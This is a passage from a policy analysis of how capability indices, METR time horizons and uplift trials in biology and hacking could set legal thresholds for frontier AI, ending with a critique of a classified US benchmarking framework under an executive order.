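The uncertainty around an ECI score is also hard to use in court. To draw their error bars, Ho and colleagues varied one model's estimated ability until the overall error of the fit rose by 5%. This shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it does not give the probability that a model's score is above 160. They also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Those benchmarks matter most for scoring the leading models.

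A deeper objection is that one number cannot describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede this and say they chose a single scale for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software bugs and worse than predicted on a test that uses images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. The single scale still predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

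Even a perfect index would show very little difference between the leading companies. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the whole group was about four months apart. An index could help the European Commission show that a model belongs with "the most advanced" ones, but the Commission could hardly use it to justify treating the fifth-best model differently from the eighth.

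### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis's index is simpler because it is a weighted average of a model's scores on a set list of tests. If a law named four tests with equal weights, a model that scored 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% would get 50%. Anyone could check the calculation, and other models' results could not change the score. The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the Commission is also a weighted sum.

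The drawbacks of a plain average are that every model must take every test, somebody has to choose the weights, and scores stop being comparable over time whenever a test is replaced. Missing results would be a much smaller problem for a regulator than for researchers, because a law can require companies to run every test. The ECI's method would help most when tests are replaced. A regulator could use a plain average to decide who is covered, and an ECI-style fit to find the equivalent threshold when it changes the tests.

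### How METR measures task length

METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience but are new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who already knew the code could be much faster.

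The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length t, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The slope s sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles.

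A time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success applies to tasks of that length as a group, but a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

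### Which success rate?

Suppose a law covers any model that "can complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours". An invented model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is shorter by this many halvings:

ln(4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.31

16 ÷ 2^2.31 ≈ 3.2 hours

The model is well over the eight-hour line if the law uses a 50% success rate, and well under it if the law uses 80%. On tasks of exactly eight hours, it would succeed about 65% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the slope stays the same, choosing 80% instead of 50% delays the start of the duty by 2.31 doublings, or about eight months. The company could easily release several models in that time.

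The gap in the example is realistic. When GPT-5 was released, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, so its two horizons differed by a factor of more than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was about ten.

A legislature would therefore have to write the success rate into the law. The lower rate suits a danger such as hacking, where one success is enough to cause harm. A very high rate, such as 99%, would be impractical because, according to METR, measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

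### METR's November 2026 results

In May 2026 METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported the first results on the harder set in November. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

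Models did less well on work that needs judgement, although they are improving there too. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. A company could therefore fairly argue that a 27-hour horizon does not prove that its model can take over AI research.

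### One model on both sides of the line

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a horizon depends on the method. In a research note, METR (2026) recalculated the model's result in several defensible ways. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and had an AI estimate how long they would take people. This is how the model would have fared against an eight-hour line:

| Method | Time horizon | Over eight hours? |
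|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | Yes |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Both of those corrections | 5 h 20 min | No |
| Standard method, 80% success | About 1 h 10 min | No |
| WeirdML's tasks | 37.7 h | Yes |

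In response to worries about its method, METR says that most reasonable alternatives stay within its published margin of error, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistics. That is a good answer for a researcher who wants to follow progress, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the margin for this model (5.3 to 66 hours) included the threshold.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans is a large part of the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra adds that long tasks have such estimates more often than short ones, so the times are least certain at the task lengths used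 to measure the best models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how often a legislature should review a threshold than to whether a given model has crossed it.

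In the second row of the table, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR assumed that the model had done better. This counterintuitive result occurs because, when a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, only a shallow curve can fit those failures, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%. A company could therefore lower its model's 50% horizon by making the model more reliable on short tasks.

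The remedy is to use the same slope for every model. METR found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the others it tried, and Nguyen and Fithian adopted it as their starting point because it beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both horizons rank models in the same order.

### Are the units equal?

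Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that stay the same size across the scale, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can tell from a chart whether a new model is a big step or a small one.

When Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI bend to fit METR's data, it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for models, even though some took people 15 times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time was still a good predictor of difficulty over the whole set, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that the relationship may have new flat or steep stretches for longer tasks.

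None of this rules out a single fixed threshold, because a regulator only has to know which side of it a model is on. Unequal units are a problem when applying a law requires arithmetic with them, for example if duties are added each time the horizon doubles or the threshold rises automatically every year.

The same caution applies to converting one measure into the other. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. This rule of thumb is fine for a chart, but a company could reasonably object if a regulator used it to infer a time horizon that nobody had measured.

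### Who would run the measure?

A time-horizon test takes METR at least one to two weeks, including about 1,000 runs and a check for cheating. A developer that gave METR early access could have the result before release. But METR tests the models it has time for and does not promise to cover every important release. In the summer of 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. A legal duty can't depend on whether a nonprofit has enough staff, so the government would have to pay for the testing or do it itself.

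METR publishes its analysis code and data, and Epoch AI publishes the code for the ECI, but repeating the tests is harder than checking the calculations. About 85% of the tasks in METR's earlier set are private, so a company could check the arithmetic but could not rerun most of the tasks. The ECI includes scores from outside sources that tested models with different scaffolds, and two regulators using the same code would get different answers if they started from different scores.

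Each measure also belongs to a private organization that can change it. Epoch AI holds full rights to the ECI, chooses the benchmarks and may revisit the two models that set the scale. Google DeepMind, whose models a law would cover, funded the paper behind the index and supplied two of its authors. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026), corrected a statistical mistake in March and added harder tasks in November. All three changes improved the measure, but the March correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to lower a model's horizon from 9 hours to about 7 without anyone retesting it.

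A statute could avoid this by naming a dated version of the measure. An agency could also adopt its own copy and publish every change before it took effect. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code, added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and used the resulting private version in safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The private scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If every developer did the same, each could track its own progress, but a regulator could not set a single threshold for the whole industry.

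### Gaming and danger

Selective reporting can distort an ECI score, as it can any other test result. Epoch AI limits this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the benchmarks than other developers do, so those models may look stronger than they are.

Specialized models are a more serious problem, because a threshold on the general index could miss them. Epoch AI warns that a model can be very capable in one field and still get a low general score. For example, a developer could build a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

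Separate indices for particular fields would help. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and hacking. The hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working method of attack) for a known weakness. That is close to a real danger, though an attacker also has to find the weakness. One rule would have to change before a legislature relied on these indices. Epoch AI calculates a field score only if a model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two of the tests. A model that got 97% on all the hacking tests would have no score, so a law based on the index would not cover it, even if it were the most capable model at hacking.

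METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon is most relevant to the fear that AI will automate AI research. It is a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

People often read more into the number than this. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many posts that share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that inference. Real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer cannot score, and models do worse on messier tasks.

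### Proposals that use index values

No law uses either measure, but two proposals from 2026 show how one might. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government slow the most advanced AI development. Under one option, companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serve customers and another, perhaps 25%, for safety work that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums in response to capabilities, which it would measure with something like the ECI, including some private benchmarks to make it harder to game.

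This is a sensible way to use a noisy number. If the required share rose gradually with the index, an error of 2 points would change a company's obligation slightly, whereas with a single cutoff the same error could determine whether the company had any obligation.

The other proposal does set a single threshold. In a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd proposes that companies commit at least 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the ECI. The 25% is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 is based on a comparison of damage. The post puts the cost of the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion and that of the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of the hack, and the post assumes that the danger doubles with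 every 5 points on the index, so AI attacks would match the nuclear disaster at about 205.

With $4.5 billion as the cost of the hack, the nuclear disaster was about 156 times as bad, or 7.3 doublings:

169 + 7.3 × 5 ≈ 205

The post calls its assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the result is very sensitive to it. The line would be at 198 if danger doubled every 4 points and at 213 if it doubled every 6. The 5-point figure comes from Epoch AI's rough comparison with time horizons, which concerned the length of software tasks, not damage.

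Two members of the group behind the August proposal have since published a version that needs no capability score. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes to making models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures, and companies would then cut that share, for example to 15%. The auditor would still have to decide which work makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that this is hard to define exactly.

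## How can a test score be tied to real-world harm?

American AI laws are fairly precise about the harm they aim to prevent. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's final law uses the same figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. So does the FRONTIER Act. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without such figures.

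Benchmark results aren't measured in deaths or dollars, and these legal definitions don't set a probability at which a risk becomes "material". A one-in-ten chance of disaster each year surely qualifies, but the laws don't specify whether one in 10,000 does. Someone therefore has to decide how likely the harm must be, and then which score indicates that likelihood.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets a baseline for comparison by excluding risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A high score on a chemistry exam therefore proves little by itself, because the answers may be in a textbook. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more the model helps than the ordinary internet does. A developer cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

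### From a score to a yearly loss

Suppose a regulator wants to justify a legal line at 60% on a hacking benchmark. The score has to predict how well the model does the real task, and that performance has to help an attacker do something that was previously out of reach. The regulator then needs three more figures, which combine like this:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

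Take an invented attack that 20 groups a year attempt, that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and that does $5 billion of damage. A new model raises the chance of success to 3 in 1,000:

20 × 0.1% × $5 billion = $100 million

20 × 0.3% × $5 billion = $300 million

These are long-run averages, and in most years the loss would be zero. The chance of at least one success in a year would rise from about 2% to about 6%.

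The inputs are of very uneven quality:

| Link | Where the figure comes from today |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Direct measurement |
| Performance on the real task | Partly measured, in simulated networks and laboratories |
| Uplift to an attacker | A few human trials, mostly of 2025 models |
| Attempts per year | Expert guesses, since failed attacks rarely become public |
| Chance of success | Expert guesses, with trial results for some steps |
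| Damage per success | Past incidents, and guesses about anything worse |

An expert could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attempts. With 2 attempts a year instead of 20, the model would raise expected harm from $10 million to $30 million. With 200, the increase would be from $1 billion to $3 billion. If the damage were also ten times larger, the figures would be $10 billion and $30 billion.

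To set a threshold, the regulator starts with the harm the legislature will tolerate and works back to a test score. Suppose the limit is $200 million a year, and experts think the chance of success rises evenly from 0.1% with a model that scores 40% to 0.3% with one that scores 60%. With 20 attempts a year, expected harm reaches the limit when the chance of success is 0.2%, so the threshold is a score of 50%. It falls to 43% with 30 attempts a year and rises to 57% with 15. If the estimated number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, no score works as a threshold. At 200 attempts, expected harm exceeds the limit even without a model, and at 2 attempts it stays far below the limit even with a model that scores 60%.

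The model triples the expected harm regardless of how many attempts there are or how much damage each success does, provided that it changes neither. A regulator can therefore defend a claim about uplift much more easily than one about the harm in dollars. But tripling a negligible risk leaves it negligible, so someone still has to judge whether the original risk was worth worrying about. The expected harm could also more than triple if the model's help tempts more people to try.

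### Novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups, which spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

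Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through almost every procedure. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

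"No significant uplift" is a fair summary of this result, but a regulator should not read it as "no uplift". The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the invented example, a doubling would add $100 million a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists large enough samples of participants among the conditions for a meaningful threshold, and this trial did not meet that condition even though it was the largest of its kind.

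The results are very different for work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and were from the same generation as those Active Site used. On their own, the models often did better than the novices using them.

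The same generation of models made novices four times as accurate on written tests but had no clear effect on whether they could complete the lab work. A law that treated the test result as a measure of danger would greatly overstate how much these models could help a novice in 2025.

The result of the Active Site trial may reflect both the participants' lack of manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, and wrong advice from the models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If manual skill were the only obstacle, better models would not change the result much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested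 the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

Some of the 27 people who used the wrong pieces might have failed anyway. But the reanalysis makes the trial much less reassuring, because models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. UK AISI's reported results are also more worrying than Active Site's. Its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

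Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the late-2026 models, likely because such trials are slow and expensive. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on every model. That is probably the most a regulator can hope for, and it would mean that the law's link between score and uplift always rested on models at least one generation old.

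Trials of novices also leave out trained scientists, who have less to learn and could do more harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can help experts achieve more than they otherwise could by letting them test far more designs. A threshold based on novice uplift would not measure this gain among experts.

### From laboratory success to an outbreak

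Even a perfect laboratory trial would leave most of the steps between a test score and real-world harm to guesswork. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to put numbers on the remaining steps in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question included outbreaks caused by accidental leaks.

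The forecasters' median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. They judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out.

If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, raising the annual risk of one from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion a year to expected harm. But in the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters put the risk before any uplift between 0.005% and 1%, which means an expected harm of $50 million to $10 billion a year. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They had also just been badly wrong about an easier question, with a median forecast that 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks.

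### Hacking trials

Uplift trials in hacking have gone out of date even faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one at the research institute RAND for UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried three complete attacks of increasing difficulty, half of them with access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without models. Refusals may have lowered the results, because half of the people with access had a model decline a request.

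RAND published that study on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The retest gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as agents, using models available in April. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The first study was therefore out of date before it appeared, and AI capabilities have since advanced much further, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking over UK AISI's hardest network.

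The retest also undermines the usual way of measuring uplift, which is a trial comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't. When the agent does all the work, the person's skill hardly matters, and a test of the model alone becomes a better guide to what a novice could do. For hacking, the first steps from a test score to real-world harm have therefore become shorter and easier to measure. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about defence, since RAND's challenges had no defenders and defenders have AI too.

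Researchers also disagree about which attackers gain most from AI. In RAND's first study, novices appeared to. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it, and up to 4.1 times as many when only elite teams were compared. The organizers did not assign teams at random, so the teams that chose AI may have been better to begin with. This disagreement matters for the formula because helping novices mainly increases the number of attempts, while helping experts mainly increases the chance of success and the damage.

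### Putting the whole chain into a model

The most complete attempt to join these links is by the nonprofit SaferAI and its partners. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.

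To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into stages, such as getting in and moving between machines. Every stage has to work, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance at each:

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

0.6^5 ≈ 8%

Raising each chance from 50% to 60% makes the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. A modest improvement in a benchmark score could therefore mean a large change in risk, and a modest error by the expert who interprets the score could make the risk estimate much too high or too low.

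To make the link to benchmarks, the researchers described to experts a task from Cybench or from BountyBench, another set of hacking problems, and asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve it. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human reviewed the answers.

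In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses. The size of the increase is much less certain. Human and simulated experts both assessed one scenario, and the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities but not on numbers of attackers, attempts or dollars. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, which is a good reason not to put them in a statute.

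The risk models also measure something different from the harm defined in American law. They add up losses over a year, most of which could come from thousands of small frauds, while SB 53 counts only a single incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 5,000 companies in separate attacks would do $5 billion of harm without meeting that definition. A regulator who used such a risk model would have to leave out the small incidents and rely on the rare, extreme cases where data are thinnest.

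### How nuclear and chemical regulators justify a number

Nuclear regulators also have to set limits on disasters that almost never happen. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started with a goal the public could understand, which was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year.

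Nobody can measure that directly, so the Commission also uses a stand-in. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a fleet of about 95 reactors, that limit works out to roughly once a century. Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and can check the estimate against decades of experience. Even so, the Commission treats these numbers as goals and relies mainly on engineering rules that inspectors can enforce.

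Aviation regulators similarly limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators have data and well-understood types of failure, and AI regulators have neither. A more basic difference is that an attacker may wait for the moment when a failure will do the most damage, while the timing of a valve's failure does not depend on the damage it will do.

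Chemical safety law is a closer model for a trigger. An American plant that keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in one process must have a programme to prevent accidents. The EPA ranked toxic chemicals by how poisonous they are and how easily they spread through the air, then gave each a limit between 500 and 20,000 pounds, without deriving the limits from expected deaths. A plant above the limit has to work out what its worst release would do. The trigger therefore depends on a property anyone can measure, and the plant makes the difficult estimate of harm afterwards, for its own site.

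An AI regulator could copy this by ranking capabilities on how much harm they could do and how easily people could misuse them, and publishing the method. It would still have to explain each judgement, as any court reviewing the number would expect.

### Risk, capability or precaution?

Murray and colleagues want policymakers to work towards thresholds in terms of expected harm. Their best argument is that a capability threshold cannot show whether a company's safeguards are enough. If the invented model adds $200 million of harm a year and a safeguard stops 90% of it, the added harm falls to $20 million, but the model's score with safeguards off does not change. They also think people can agree on a tolerable level of harm more easily than on a tolerable benchmark score.

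The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but considers them too hard to apply at present. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise". Its members have a stake in the answer because they would have to comply with any such law, but the evidence above supports them on this point. If each company calculated its own expected harm, two companies with identical models could honestly get answers that differed by a factor of ten.

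The FRONTIER Act would have this problem. Its test is whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A company with billions of dollars in sales could almost always claim benefits above the $300 million in the invented example. An assessor who used the pessimistic guesses of 200 attempts and $50 billion in damage could reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

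Naming the harmful outcome in advance does only a little to tie a test score to it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) links its biology tests to two catastrophic outcomes from the company's safety policy, which makes clear why each test is included. But the tests cover only knowledge and experimental design, and the report acknowledges that other abilities could matter too. Estimating the likelihood of either outcome from those scores would also require evidence about the other steps between the tested abilities and the outcome.

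The precautionary view is that waiting for proof takes too long. The METR post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop and they improve with use. Precaution also has drawbacks, since a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some legitimate scientists. And the principle sets no limit on how far to go, because almost any capable model could help someone do harm.

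The three approaches fit different duties. Precaution is a good enough reason to make a company test its model or prepare safeguards. A capability threshold informed by risk is the most workable trigger. The regulator would do the uncertain calculation once, publish every input with its range, and choose a score that companies can test against. It would have to repeat the calculation whenever a new trial changed an input. An estimate of the particular model's risk with its safeguards on should inform the decision about whether to restrict it.

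The METR post describes a few months of higher risk between trials as acceptable, but only if the company can still tighten its safeguards when a trial goes badly. A company cannot do that after publishing its model's weights. For open-weight models, the regulator would therefore have to act on the benchmark score and a cautious guess about uplift, before any trial could confirm that guess.

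## Can a test be secret if the law must be knowable?

A regulator who publishes a test soon spoils it, because the questions end up in training data. Some questions are also dangerous. The answer to a good virology question may explain how to rescue a failed experiment, and a realistic hacking task may depend on an unfixed software flaw. But people are entitled to know what a law requires, and a company that a regulator places above a threshold needs to see the evidence to respond to it.

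A regulator can keep some parts of a test secret and publish others, and the reasons for secrecy are much better for some parts:

| What the regulator could withhold | Reason to withhold it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Contamination, dangerous knowledge | The chance to find faulty questions |
| Tools, attempts and token budget | They may reveal an agency's own hacking methods | The ability to run a similar test itself |
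| The threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Knowing whether the law applies |
| Scores and transcripts | Transcripts repeat the questions | The means to challenge the result |
| The procedure | Very little | The ability to plan |

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that relies on a secret capability test. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

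The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it early. The developer can also help choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or approval system. Under Section 5(c), the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government, so a company could not use it to sue over a wrong decision.

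Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified. It quotes an official saying that just because things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", a term much vaguer than a score on a hacking test. It also excludes open models, although openness is unrelated to capability and open releases cannot be reversed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, summarizes other reports that the model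 would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with all access logged and the company's own employees given only restricted access.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit behind that filing sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest redacted. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the framework itself, only seven pages long, and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages name the partners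 cleared for early access to a covered model, so the government seems to have been treating models as covered before it had finished the framework.

The exemption the government cited for the framework applies only to properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the document later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

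### Is the secrecy justified?

There is a strong case for keeping the questions secret. An NSA hacking test might use unknown software flaws or reveal the agency's own techniques, and a foreign developer could train a model on the questions if they were public. There is also some reason to hide the names of the trusted partners. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would show spies where to look for an unreleased model.

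None of this explains why the public can't know how the review works, who carries it out or how a company can object. The government says it cannot release any part of the seven pages on its own, but at least some of a document about procedure should be harmless to release.

The threshold would also be hard to hide from the companies it is meant for. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test that ranks models much as the NSA's does. Each time the developer asks whether a model is covered, the answer narrows the range where the threshold could be. If each answer halved the range, five answers would narrow 100 points to about 3. Random variation would make the estimate less precise, but a large developer that submits many models would still learn roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer would not.

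That advantage for large companies is one of the critics' main complaints. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions, and that more than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models or thresholds applied. In a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

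The framework was still secret in October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asks, among other things, whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified test but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The agency's role may also grow, since its deputy director wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

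### Fair notice in American law

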